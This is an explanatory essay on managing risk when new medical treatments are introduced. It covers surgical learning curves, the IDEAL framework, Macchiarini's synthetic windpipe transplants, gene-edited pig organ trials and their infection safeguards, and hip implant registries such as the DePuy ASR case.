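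Clinical trials later showed that keyhole surgery caused fewer complications overall than open surgery. Surgeons had adopted the better operation before anyone knew it was better, and while most of them were beginners at it.

*The Learning-Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) measured the effect of inexperience by following 55 surgeons through 8,839 keyhole operations. Thirteen surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries, 90% of them within a surgeon's first 30 cases. The surgeon's experience with the operation was the only significant predictor of an injury. In the paper's statistical model, the risk was 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

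A Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite found a smaller drop in the injury rate, from 1.3% in a surgeon's first 50 cases to 0.35% afterwards. Some of the injuries involved surgeons who had done more than 100 cases. Studies of how the errors happen suggest that the video image itself misleads surgeons about what they are looking at, and practice may not fully correct this.

A learning curve also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that every exposure carries the same risk. On Moore and Bennett's figures, the chance of at least one bile duct injury in 50 operations is 8% if one surgeon does them all with the skill expected at a fiftieth case, but 58% if 50 surgeons each do their first. An early series by a few experts is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when other surgeons take up the technique. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy after the learning curve* reports 1,674 consecutive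 keyhole operations at one institution without a bile duct injury. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.18% for that institution's surgeons, but the risk in a new surgeon's first case could be nearly ten times as high.

Moore and Bennett suggested that hospitals might require surgeons to get past the early part of the learning curve before letting them operate freely. Someone still has to be each surgeon's first patient, so the practical question is who supervises the early operations. In a Japanese study, eight surgeons did ten supervised operations during training, while eight others had only two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. This fourfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though the study was small and the surgeons reported their own complications by questionnaire.

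Experience with one keyhole operation also doesn't carry over completely to the next. Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at removing gallbladders. When they moved on to a keyhole operation for acid reflux, most already had the basic skills, yet they needed another 25 to 30 cases.

### The IDEAL framework

In the 1990s *The Lancet* published a commentary, "Surgical research or comic opera", that mocked the quality of surgeons' studies. Surgeons replied angrily that randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, often could not handle the special problems of their work. Later research partly supported them, according to *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL* by McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues. Surgeons and research specialists met at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 to work out an alternative, which they published in *The Lancet*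 in 2009. They called it IDEAL, after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study.

Hirst and colleagues updated the framework after consulting 56 experts. They added preclinical work and ethical guidance. They also recommended keeping a registry, a record of every use and its outcome, from the first patients onward. The original version left registries to the last stage.

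| Stage | Patients and surgeons | Question | Study design | What surgeons should report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | No patients | Which harms to the first patient can researchers predict or avoid? | Bench tests, simulators, cadavers, animals, computer models | Design, subjects and results, though some technical details may stay secret |
| 1. Idea | Fewer than ten patients; one surgeon or a small team | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | Structured case reports | The technique in enough detail to copy, how they chose patients, and every harm |
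| 2a. Development | A few tens of patients; a few surgeons, usually in one hospital | Is the operation stable enough for others to copy? | Small study that follows patients forward in time | Every case in order, every change and the reason for it, and everyone they turned away |
| 2b. Exploration | Usually over 100 patients; many surgeons in several hospitals | Have surgeons settled the issues that could ruin a randomised trial? | Joint study across hospitals, or a small trial run | Short-term results, learning curves, and differences between surgeons and groups of patients |
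| 3. Assessment | Many patients and surgeons | How does it compare with current treatment? | Randomised trial where possible | A publicly registered plan and all relevant results |
| 4. Long-term study | Everyone who has the operation | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in how surgeons use it? | Registry | A short standard record for each patient, with analysis at times or warning signs set in advance |

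Robotic removal of the oesophagus is an example of stage 2a. A team of two surgeons reported every patient in order from the first robotic case, including blood loss, operating time, length of stay and complications. They marked and explained each change in technique so that other surgeons would not have to repeat their mistakes.

Stage 2b can save researchers from running a useless trial. In a study of treatments for fibroids (growths in the womb), patients at 20 centres chose between two kinds of surgery and focused ultrasound. Complications and short-term recovery differed so much that surgeons could have little doubt which treatment did better on them. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to find a difference. The only question still worth a trial was how often the fibroids came back.

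Between stages, surgeons have to decide whether to go on. To leave stage 1, they need proof that the idea works, technical success, apparent safety and some prospect of benefit. To leave stage 2a, they must have stopped making major changes to the operation. Stage 2b ends when they agree on what the operation consists of, who should have it, what to compare it with, and how to allow for learning curves. These stage gates are loose. IDEAL gives no figure for "apparent safety", and one would be hard to choose after a handful of patients.

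### Why not randomise from the first patient?

IDEAL gives surgeons reasons to delay a randomised trial. While the technique is still changing, a trial compares the standard treatment with several different operations, some of which the surgeons may have abandoned by publication. While surgeons are still learning, the results also reflect their inexperience. In a trial of 1,000 keyhole gallbladder operations, Moore and Bennett's model would predict 17 bile duct injuries if each operation were the surgeon's first, and about two if each were the surgeon's fiftieth. Planners also need a rough estimate of the benefit to calculate how many patients to recruit, and surgeons who disagree about which patients are suitable will struggle to run a trial together.

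Waiting to run a randomised trial also has drawbacks. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the early patients did worse than they would have done with the old operation. By the time the technique is stable, surgeons and patients may be so convinced of its merits that they refuse to let chance decide who gets it. Hirst and colleagues therefore want the trial to take place soon after the operation becomes stable and before its use spreads. Surgeons adopted keyhole gallbladder removal so fast that there would have been little time for such a trial.

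The argument for waiting seems convincing for the first few dozen patients, when one team is still working out what the operation is. It weakens as more surgeons join, because each new group of beginners exposes more patients to the operation before the comparison has been made. It also doesn't excuse poor records in the meantime. McCulloch and colleagues sampled 25 early-stage studies from 2000–04 and another 25 from 2010–14, and only four in each sample described how the operation had changed. They thought IDEAL had probably contributed only slightly to whatever progress surgical research had made. Surgeons can review old cases quickly and cheaply, and journals still publish the results.

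### Which stage is this?

A surgeon who wants to follow IDEAL first has to work out which stage an operation has reached, and many have struggled. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) covers 48 papers that used the framework, found in searches up to June 2020. Forty-two described a single case or a series of cases, and only one was a randomised trial. None defined words such as "new" or "innovation", and some described the same operation as new, modified and established. Two papers on stage 1 described the technique as stable, although under IDEAL a technique is not expected to be stable until the end of stage 2a.

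To justify their choice of stage, 36 papers cited weaknesses in the published evidence and 32 cited unknown safety or feasibility. Only one cited its own safety results as a reason for moving to the next stage. Seventeen either did not report ethics approval or said that they had not needed or obtained it, although IDEAL calls for ethics review in stages 1 to 3.

Olivier and colleagues found similar confusion in their larger collection. One study labelled stage 1 had 37 patients. Another counted a laboratory simulation as stage 1 and its first three patients as stage 2a, so its labels were one stage ahead of the framework's.

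One problem is that IDEAL tells surgeons to work out their stage from what others have published. Many new techniques never reach a journal, and failed ones are probably the least likely to. Hospitals also settle on a stable technique at different times. Richards and colleagues would rather classify an operation by how much evidence exists about its risks than by how new it is. That seems more useful, since an operation can be routine for one team and untried by another, though someone would still have to judge the evidence honestly.

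### Paolo Macchiarini's synthetic windpipes

Paolo Macchiarini, a chest surgeon, joined Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and Karolinska Institutet, the medical university linked to it, at the end of 2010. He was famous for a 2008 operation in Barcelona using a specially prepared windpipe from a dead donor, which his team had reported as a success. According to *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), an inquiry commissioned by the university's board, the university had also received some references that included doubts about his research and a warning of falsehoods in his CV. Nobody passed these on to the committee that handled the appointment.

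In Stockholm, Macchiarini switched from donor windpipes to synthetic ones, coated with bone marrow cells and combined with drugs to stimulate growth. Researchers had tried various artificial windpipes in animals, with mixed results, but nobody had tested this combination in a whole animal. The hospital later asked Kjell Asplund, a retired professor of medicine, to investigate. Region Stockholm's summary of the investigation, *The Macchiarini case* (2016), concludes that it was too early to try the procedure in humans, even in a research study.

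The first patient was a 36-year-old man living in Iceland whose windpipe cancer seemed to have returned. An American assessment had found no treatment left except palliative care. Macchiarini operated in June 2011, and the man went home after about a month but had to return in November with worsening airway symptoms. That month *The Lancet* published Macchiarini's account of the operation, and he gave a synthetic windpipe to a second patient, a 30-year-old American who had heard about the first and whose cancer had not spread. The American died suddenly in March 2012, and apparently no autopsy was done.

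The third patient was a 22-year-old Turkish woman whose windpipe was severely injured during surgery for sweaty hands. Macchiarini gave her a synthetic windpipe in the summer of 2012 and, when it began to collapse, another in July 2013. She lost her oesophagus, her kidneys failed, and she needed hospital care for years. She died in March 2017. The first patient had died in January 2014, according to the timeline in Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case*. The autopsy found that the implant had come loose and that his chest was chronically infected, but found no cancer.

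In the four Stockholm operations, Macchiarini used three different synthetic materials, partly because the earlier ones were too stiff or hard to sew. IDEAL expects surgeons to make changes in stage 2a, but Asplund's inquiry took these changes as a sign that too little was known about the materials to put them in patients at all. Macchiarini and his colleagues carried out eight synthetic windpipe transplants between 2011 and 2014, some outside Sweden, according to The Journal (2023). Seven of the patients later died.

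The hospital maintained that the transplants were compassionate treatment for severely ill people with no other options, and so did not count as research or need an ethics review. Asplund's inquiry found that the operations were research, that an ethics board would very probably have refused them, and that none of the three patients had faced an immediate threat to life. The two men would probably have died of cancer eventually, and the woman's infections were a serious danger, but there was time to ask for a second opinion.

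The hospital's own checks did little to make up for the missing review. Specialists from several departments met before the first two patients' operations, but they didn't discuss the scientific evidence or the likely risks. They held no such meeting before either of the third patient's transplants. The inquiry could find a signed consent form only for the first patient, and judged that the form's wording made it impossible to understand what he was agreeing to.

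**Complaints about the published reports.** In 2014 four doctors at the hospital, three of whom had co-authored some of the papers, complained that Macchiarini's articles described the patients' condition too favourably. At first much of the attention went to whether the doctors had looked at medical records without permission. The university asked an outside expert, Bengt Gerdin, to investigate, and in May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed research misconduct. That August the university's head cleared Macchiarini anyway, relying on new material in the surgeon's defence without asking Gerdin about it. In the same decision, Karolinska Institutet (2015) conceded that the line between treatment and research needed to be defined better.

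A Swedish television documentary in January 2016 finally forced the university to act. Its head resigned in February, and it dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018 the university reversed its earlier decision and found seven researchers responsible for misconduct in six articles. It also judged another 31 authors blameworthy, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case*. *The Lancet* retracted two papers on the Barcelona operation in 2023.

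In 2022 a district court gave Macchiarini a suspended sentence for causing bodily harm to one patient and acquitted him on the other two charges. Both sides appealed. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) found him guilty of gross assault in all three cases and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. It found no emergency in the first two cases. It accepted that the third was an emergency but still called the operation indefensible. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

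### When the inventor decides whether to continue

The court accepted that Macchiarini hoped the method would work, but convicted him because he had understood that the operations might injure the patients and had been indifferent to whether they did. An inventor's sincere hope therefore does little to protect patients, and it may make the inventor slower to see that something has gone wrong.

By the second operation, the first patient had lived with his implant for only five months and was just beginning to get worse. A careful reviewer might have seen only new symptoms, and would have had to insist on waiting. By the third operation, the first patient had been coming back to the hospital for more than six months and the second was dead, so a reviewer would have needed only to read the first patient's notes and ask why the second had died. Asplund's inquiry found that the hospital had not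 gathered enough information about the first patient before either operation, especially the third. It suggested that Macchiarini's overly positive account might have been why nobody questioned the operations.

The university relied on the surgeon's word in other decisions too. When it considered extending Macchiarini's contract in 2013, the department asked him to describe the work and used his answer in its proposal, according to Heckscher and colleagues. The hospital had already objected to the transplants by then and was about to end its part of the contract, but the university extended its own part.

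IDEAL existed throughout, but it was voluntary, and it is weakest on the move from stage 1 to stage 2a, where this case went wrong. Hirst and colleagues recommend an independent group to monitor results from stage 2a onwards. For the move into that stage, they list what the decision depends on but do not say who should make it, which in practice can leave it to the surgeon. Macchiarini's operations took planning, and somebody outside the team can usually review a planned operation before it happens. Such a review has drawbacks, because the surgeon knows the operation best and a cautious committee may delay a treatment that a dying patient cannot wait for.

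The reviewer also has to be independent of the institution. Karolinska Institutet had cited the transplants as research successes when accounting for its funding, so it had a reason to believe in them. AI companies that judge whether their own models are ready for release have a similar conflict of interest. In his inquiry, Asplund recommended giving individual staff as little room as possible to start untried methods without outside review, and he saw no reason this should prevent bold research.

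Hirst and colleagues also want surgeons to register every first-in-human operation, including the failures. They suggest legal protection like that for accident investigations in transport, because surgeons may hesitate if a candid report could be used against them in court. This protection might bring in more honest reports of failure, but it would not have been enough in Stockholm, where the published reports were misleading and the accurate information was in the patients' medical records.

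## Pig organs in human patients

A synthetic windpipe can injure only its recipient, but an animal's organ could also carry a virus that spreads to the patient's family, hospital staff and then strangers. This is a third-party risk, a danger to people who neither use the treatment nor agreed to it. Surgeons want to use pig organs anyway because human organs are scarce. Michigan Public (2025) put the American waiting list at more than 103,000 people, about 17 of whom die each day.

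### From baboons to brain-dead bodies

Human antibodies attack certain sugars on pig cells and can quickly destroy an ordinary pig organ, so breeders edit the pigs' genes. Pigs from United Therapeutics, an American company, have ten edits. Three switch off the genes that make the sugars, and a fourth keeps the organ from growing too large. The other six add human genes that restrain clotting, inflammation and immune attack.

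Nobody is sure which of these edits are essential. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation* (Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues, 2026) also warns that pigs with the same edits can produce different amounts of the human proteins. Most of these pigs are clones, and cloning does not fully reset the controls on a cell's genes. Two patients in the same trial may therefore get slightly different treatments.

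Pig hearts have kept baboons alive for up to 195 days, and a pig kidney has worked in another primate for more than two years. But monkeys had also tolerated TGN1412. Before transplanting pig organs into living patients, surgeons also tested them in people who were brain-dead but whose hearts were still beating. A team in New York was the first to do this, in September 2021, according to NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins*.

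*Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era* reports that two early kidney tests of this kind lasted 54 hours and showed no rejection. A later kidney worked for 61 days. The immune system attacked it during that time, and the team reversed the attack with drugs, apparently without permanent damage, according to NYU Langone Health's *Targeting Immune Responses May Save Future Organ Transplants*. The longer test taught the surgeons much more. Infections turned out to matter a great deal, however, and the test could not show which ones a patient might catch at home, because the body stayed in intensive care.

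### The first heart

The first living patients received pig organs under expanded access, which the FDA can use to let someone with a serious or life-threatening illness have an unapproved treatment outside a trial. Doctors learn from one case at a time, with no planned number of patients and no comparison group.

David Bennett was 57, and his heart pumped out only 10% of its blood with each beat. Four transplant programmes had refused him a human heart or an implanted pump because he had not followed earlier treatment, according to *How should cardiac xenotransplantation be initiated in Japan?*. Surgeons at the University of Maryland gave him a pig heart on 7 January 2022. Four days later he no longer needed the machine that had been doing the work of his heart and lungs.

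The new heart worked well for 47 days, though a blood test on day 20 had picked up DNA from porcine cytomegalovirus, a common pig virus. Bennett's white blood cells and antibodies had also fallen to dangerous levels, so his doctors stopped one of the drugs that suppressed his immune system and gave him pooled antibodies from human donors. On day 49 the heart suddenly began to fail. The doctors withdrew life support on day 60.

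The damage looked like an attack by antibodies. *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* notes that several batches of the donated antibodies stuck to the pig's cells, so the treatment itself may have contributed. The virus is another possible cause, and nobody can separate the effects of the two from a single patient.

*Impact of porcine cytomegalovirus on long-term orthotopic cardiac xenotransplant survival* had already reported in 2020 that pig hearts carrying this virus lasted less than 30 days in baboons, and it called for breeders to eliminate the virus from donor pigs. Bennett's donor came from a line of pigs that the breeders tested every three months, and the tests for this virus had come back negative. A test can miss a dormant virus if it looks in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Researchers have since been working on standard, more reliable tests. In Bennett's case, researchers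 found the virus active in the transplanted heart but saw no sign of it multiplying in his own organs, according to *Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans*.

The Maryland team watched complement, a group of blood proteins that helps destroy foreign cells, more closely in the second heart patient. A tissue sample on day 13 showed complement on the heart, and the doctors switched to a drug that blocks it at a later step. They also found that blood tests of how well the drug was working were a better guide than tissue samples, which can stay positive after the attack has ended.

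### Kidneys since 2024

The kidney is a safer organ to start with, because a patient whose pig kidney fails can usually go back to dialysis. These were the first four living recipients.

| Recipient | Transplant | Time with the kidney | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Slayman | March 2024, Boston | 52 days | He died of heart problems that his doctors considered unrelated |
| Lisa Pisano | April 2024, New York | 47 days | Damage that suggested an antibody attack |
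| Towana Looney | November 2024, New York | 130 days | Rejection after doctors reduced her immune-suppressing drugs |
| Tim Andrews | January 2025, Boston | 271 days | Damage to small blood vessels after a similar reduction |

Pisano was already very ill and had just received a mechanical heart pump. The pig kidney she received had a single gene edit and came with tissue from the pig's thymus, an organ that trains immune cells, which the team hoped would help her body learn to accept the kidney. Tests suggested that this partly worked, but the kidney swelled and failed, and she died in July 2024. For Looney, the New York team used a kidney with all ten edits.

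Looney's antibodies would have reacted against almost any human donor. On day 17 they attacked the pig kidney too. Her doctors filtered them from her blood and added a complement-blocking drug the team had also used in its research on brain-dead bodies, and the kidney recovered. She then had repeated severe infections. The doctors reduced the drugs suppressing her immune system, and her immune system destroyed the kidney. NYU Langone Health attributes the loss to complications from "an unrelated infection", while Eisenson and colleagues blame the rejection that followed the cut in drugs. Both accounts can be true, but the second is more useful to the next patient, because the drugs that protect a pig kidney also make infections more likely.

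Andrews's kidney also failed, but later. According to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*, his doctors treated an early rejection successfully, then reduced his immunosuppressive drugs after about six months because of an infection. Surgeons removed the kidney in October 2025.

Kidneys that leak protein may make this balance harder to strike. Four of nine baboons with pig kidneys lost large amounts of protein in their urine. Some of the newest immune-suppressing drugs are proteins, so the animals lost part of their medicine too. Looney's kidney leaked protein at times, and her doctors suspected that she was also losing medicine this way.

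In January 2026, 82 days after losing the pig kidney, Andrews received a human one, which worked immediately. Patients on the waiting list would have much less reason to accept a pig kidney if it made their bodies reject a later human one. eGenesis, the company that bred his donor pig, announced in September 2026 that five patients had received its kidneys in Boston. Three had gone more than eight months without dialysis. One of them had passed nine months, a new record, and was still in the study. Another patient, like Andrews, had since received a human kidney.

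Progress with other organs is slower. A patient in China received a pig liver while keeping his own, but surgeons removed it after 38 days because clots were damaging small blood vessels. He lived for 171 days after the transplant. Scientific American's *Transplant Rejection Is a Major Hurdle for Pig Organs* counted around a dozen living recipients of organs from gene-edited pigs over three years. Surgeons had since removed most of the organs.

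### How the company trials are staged

In 2025 surgeons in New York performed the first transplant in EXPAND, a trial sponsored by United Therapeutics. It accepts people aged 55 to 70 who have been on dialysis for at least six months. They must be either medically unsuitable for a human kidney or unlikely to get one within five years. A laboratory test must also show that their blood does not kill the pig's cells, a requirement that would probably have excluded many patients with antibodies like Looney's.

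The first group consists of six patients at two hospitals. After the first transplant, the surgeons must wait 12 weeks before doing the second, much as a drug trial doses one sentinel volunteer before the others. Once the group is at least 12 weeks past surgery, an independent committee reviews the results and decides whether the study should continue to more patients. The company then reviews the data with the FDA and plans to amend the protocol to add patients and hospitals. Eisenson and colleagues put the eventual maximum at 50 patients. In August 2026, United Therapeutics (2026) expected to complete the first group later that year, and the FDA had also cleared the company to begin a heart trial.

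The trial clearly improves on Macchiarini's windpipe transplants because the surgeon no longer decides alone whether the last patient's result justifies the next operation, and the waiting time is fixed in advance. Local committees also review the trial. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a meeting about EXPAND in Chicago.

A wait of 12 weeks, or 84 days, would have revealed what happened to Bennett, Slayman and Pisano before anyone else had surgery, but it would have missed the loss of Looney's and Andrews's kidneys. On day 84, a reviewer would have seen that Looney had recovered from an early rejection, which might even have been encouraging. By the time the committee meets, the first EXPAND patient will have had the kidney for at least 24 weeks, long enough to reveal a failure like Looney's but not one like Andrews's.

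Six patients are also a very small sample. If all six kidneys are working at 12 weeks, the true rate of failure by that point could still be as high as 39% (the upper 95% confidence bound). With 50 successes in 50 patients, that bound would fall to about 6%. The committee can therefore catch a treatment that fails often and early, but must rely on longer follow-up to detect rarer or later failures.

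eGenesis plans to start its own trial, RESTORE, in early 2027, with 33 patients aged 50 to 70 who are already waiting for a human kidney. Both trials merge the usual three phases into one. As an interview in Clinical Leader (2026) about the eGenesis kidney explains, surgeons could take a kidney out after a week to create a short first phase, but there would be little point, since each transplant tests safety and benefit together. The same interview says early patients had shown that "the first month or two post-transplant is uneventful", and that this helped to open the trial to about two-thirds of the people on the waiting list. That seems generous. Andrews had an early rejection that needed treatment, and a Boston recipient whom Eisenson and colleagues describe had one within the first week.

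### A virus that could reach other people

People have lived alongside pigs for thousands of years and know many of the infections they can catch from them, but the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* explains why that record is a poor guide to transplants. Transplanted pig tissue is connected to the patient's blood, with no skin or distance between them. The patient also takes drugs that suppress the immune system, which gives a virus more opportunity to adapt to its new host.

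Porcine endogenous retroviruses caused particular alarm in the 1990s. They are part of the pig's own DNA, so piglets inherit them however clean the farm is. Researchers found that some could infect human cells in a dish. Human blood serum normally destroys these viruses, but they become resistant after passing through human cells once. Another worry was that measures to protect the organ from human antibodies would also protect the viruses.

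In October 1997 the FDA halted every American trial that used pig cells or organs. To resume, companies had to develop sensitive tests for the virus in pig tissue and in patients, and write consent forms that explained the danger. The U.S. Public Health Service issued a guideline on general precautions in 2001.

HIV was the obvious warning, because people carried it and passed it on for years before they fell ill, and doctors needed several more years to identify it. A staged launch usually limits harm by limiting the number of procedures, but doing fewer transplants each week would not stop an infected patient from spreading an infection like HIV to other people.

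The guideline therefore starts with the animals. Breeders should keep donor pigs in closed herds, behind barriers that keep infections out, and deliver them by caesarean section where possible to prevent infection at birth. They should test the herd regularly and each source animal before use. Hospitals and companies should store samples and health records from pigs and patients for 50 years, so that if an unknown disease appears decades later, investigators can check the old samples for it.

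Patients should accept monitoring for life, even if the organ fails or surgeons remove it, and should not give blood or other tissue. The company running the trial must offer counselling to family members and other close contacts before and after the patient agrees to take part. American guidance on blood donation defines intimate contacts as sexual partners, people who share razors or toothbrushes, and health workers repeatedly exposed to a patient's blood or other fluids. Living in the same house or hugging does not count. FDA advisers recommended barring contacts, too, from giving blood.

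The guideline is advisory, but researchers have reason to follow it because the FDA can refuse to let a trial begin. The agency has gone further with organs from apes and monkeys and has told researchers not to propose such transplants until they know enough about the infections involved.

In the late 1990s, researchers checked 160 people who had been treated with living pig tissue, some of them 12 years earlier, and found no sign that a pig virus had passed to them. Eisenson and colleagues report no known transmission of the retroviruses in the newer transplants either, and do not think infection is currently the main obstacle. eGenesis has also disabled the retroviruses in its pigs by gene editing, which addresses this danger much more directly than monitoring can.

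By the rule of three, 160 clear results are still consistent with a risk of up to 1.9% per patient. That might be acceptable to someone dying of kidney failure, but it would be far too high for an infection that could spread like HIV. Most of the earlier patients also did not have whole, gene-edited organs in their bodies for months. Because the clean record is too short to justify going ahead, the case has to rest on knowledge of the viruses and on the precautions.

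### Can anyone agree to this?

Monitoring works only if patients keep attending appointments, perhaps for decades after they last felt ill. Bennett received a treatment whose public safeguards depended on his following medical instructions, even though four programmes had doubted that he would. He died too soon to show whether he would keep his promise to do so. EXPAND excludes people with a history of not following treatment if doctors think they would struggle with the trial's demands. This is sensible for public safety, but it shuts out some patients with few alternatives.

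Even a reliable patient can sincerely agree to lifelong blood tests at 60 and find them intolerable at 75. Research ethics normally allows volunteers to leave a study whenever they like, but monitoring protects the public only if these volunteers stay. In its report on consent (SACX), the American advisory committee on animal transplants paired voluntary enrolment with an agreement to fulfil responsibilities. It also listed possible isolation or quarantine among the risks to explain to patients. However, quarantine powers suit an outbreak that doctors have already noticed, and monitoring is needed to notice one. In practice, the agreement seems to be a statement of intent, which hospitals can encourage patients to honour but cannot easily enforce.

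Desperation makes even the patient's own consent less secure. Some bioethicists object to experimenting on people with so few choices. In a survey of 522 people with kidney disease, urgent need was the biggest influence on whether they would join a trial.

Close contacts are in an even weaker position. A spouse can receive counselling, but the guideline does not give them a veto, and refusing to share the risk might mean leaving a sick partner. Nobody can ask someone the patient will meet in ten years whether they accept the risk. Nurses can perhaps decline to work on the ward, if their hospital lets them.

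Members of the public cannot each give consent, so the government held an open discussion instead. It received more than 140 written comments on the draft guideline, held public workshops and planned a national advisory committee. Some participants wanted to pause all trials until that committee was working. This process gave people a useful say in the rules, but few people ever use it. In a more recent survey of 5,008 Americans, fewer than one in five were familiar with animal-to-human transplants, and 54% named infection from animals as a concern.

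Public permission of this kind also depends on the public knowing what is happening, and the move to formal trials has made that harder. According to *Xenotransplantation Literature Update*, teams now disclose much less about patients who are still being treated, as regulators require. There are good reasons to keep results confidential until a trial ends, but they are weaker for signs of an infection that could spread. Teams should report those signs to health authorities at once and to the public soon after.

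### What the precautions cost

When harm could spread, doctors and regulators try to stop it at the source and keep monitoring patients long after treatment. Regulators also reserve the right to halt a whole field because of a danger seen only in the laboratory. The 1997 halt was meant to prevent infections, so it came before anyone had found an infected patient.

That caution can lead to deaths by delaying treatment, and it is also expensive. When the guideline appeared, 13 Americans a day were dying while they waited for an organ. Most of them would have died anyway, since pig organs did not yet work, but if a treatment eventually succeeds, every month of delay harms people like them. The clean herds need special buildings, and somebody has to pay to keep samples frozen for half a century. While the rules were being developed, one infection-control specialist warned that even four or five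 transplants a year might need a dedicated team. If no pig virus ever spreads, nobody will know for certain whether the precautions prevented it or were never needed.

Patients bear some of the burden too. Andrews had a pig kidney for nine months and now has a human one, but under the guideline, doctors should keep checking him for pig infections for the rest of his life.

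## Hip implants, heart valves and the use of registries

Doctors can still follow every recipient of a pig organ individually. Once a treatment spreads to thousands of patients in hundreds of hospitals, each surgeon sees too few of them to notice that it fails more often than it should. The last stage of the IDEAL framework for new operations therefore relies on a registry. In 2007, registry analysts in Australia reported high failure rates for a metal hip, but its maker did not recall it worldwide until 2010. The American government paid for a new kind of heart valve only if hospitals entered their patients in a registry, and it kept that condition for 14 years.

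### Why a registry counts everyone

When a surgeon replaces a hip, the hospital sends the registry the patient's identity, the date, and the make and model of each part. If the patient later needs a revision, an operation to replace part of the new hip, whichever hospital performs it sends a second record, and registry staff match it to the first. The revision rate is the share of patients who have had a revision within a given time, often five years.

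Entry in the registry has to be compulsory or nearly complete, because hospitals that can choose which patients to report may leave out their failures. The product identifier lets analysts distinguish one model from dozens of others. Revision is a convenient outcome to track because there is little dispute about whether a second operation took place. Analysts also need years of follow-up and the revision rates for similar products, because some implants of every design eventually fail.

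A file of complaints doesn't include the total number of people exposed to each device. If surgeons put hip A into 40,000 people and hip B into 2,000, and reported one in every four revisions to the regulator, the file would contain those reports but neither total, so it couldn't be used to compare the two hips' revision rates.

| | Hip A | Hip B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Revisions within five years | 1,200 | 240 |
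| Complaints the regulator receives | 300 | 60 |
| True revision rate | 3% | 12% |

The regulator receives five times as many complaints about A, although B fails four times as often. Dividing complaints by sales would correct the ranking only if surgeons reported the same share of failures for both hips. If they reported just one in twenty of B's failures, the regulator would receive 12 complaints, or 0.6% of B's patients, compared with 0.75% for A, and B would look slightly safer.

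### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in 2003. It came in two versions. In hip resurfacing, the surgeon keeps the top of the thigh bone and caps it with metal. With the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, the surgeon removes the top of the bone and fits a metal ball on a stem. In both versions, the metal cap or ball moved against a metal cup. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of how the British media covered the ASR, reports that wear between the two surfaces released tiny metal particles, and that some patients developed pain that nobody could at first explain. Blood tests later showed that a resurfaced hip could be failing in someone who felt no pain.

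DePuy launched the ASR in the United States in 2005 through 510(k) clearance, according to MedCity News (2010). This route is open to devices that the FDA accepts as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and companies usually do not have to test them in patients first. A law firm's critique, *FDA Approval Process Changes Too Little Too Late*, says that DePuy claimed equivalence to at least three earlier devices and did not have to run a clinical study.

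In effect, the company presented the ASR as a new instance of a known kind, like a new bridge of a familiar design. It needed three predecessors to make that case, which should probably have raised doubts. A hip with a cup like one device's and a ball like another's can still fail in a way that neither device did, because each device's record covers only its own combination of parts.

The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and 2008, and the registry for England and Wales did so in 2009. The table shows the share of patients who had a revision within five years, based on later and fuller analyses.

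| Registry | Version | ASR | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | ASR XL | 9.3% | 3.4% for other conventional total hips |
| Australia | Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4% for other resurfacing hips |
| England and Wales | ASR XL | about 13% | 2.9% for all hip replacements |
| England and Wales | Resurfacing | about 12% | 2.9% for all hip replacements |

The Australian figures come from a 2011 analysis by de Steiger and colleagues. *2011 Australian Joint Registry Finds 10 Revision Rate for DePuy ASR* (dangerousdrugs.us, 2013) quotes the results for the ASR XL, and *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* quotes those for resurfacing. The British figures are based on 216,693 patients and appear in *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority.

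The Australian comparison is fairer because it measures each version against other hips of the same type. Both versions failed about 2.7 times as often as those hips. Estimates of the failure rate varied. DePuy's recall guide, quoted in a report from the Parliament of Australia, gave an Australian figure of 7.8% at five years, and even that was more than twice the rate for ordinary total hips.

A surgeon who had fitted 20 ASR XL hips would expect about two revisions within five years, compared with one or none for another hip, and could not distinguish that difference from bad luck. In 100 patients, the numbers would be about nine and three. An ordinary hip would still produce nine or more revisions a little under 1% of the time, so a registry comparing 100 products should expect roughly one false alarm of that size. In 500 patients, the numbers would be about 46 and 17, and chance would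 no longer be a believable explanation. Pooling a few hundred patients from many hospitals was enough to expose a problem that few surgeons could have established alone.

American regulators had much less information. The FDA had received about 300 complaints about the ASR since early 2008, according to *DePuy Hip Implant Warnings Issued Many Times Prior to Recall*, another law firm's account. The agency could not calculate a failure rate from the number of complaints alone.

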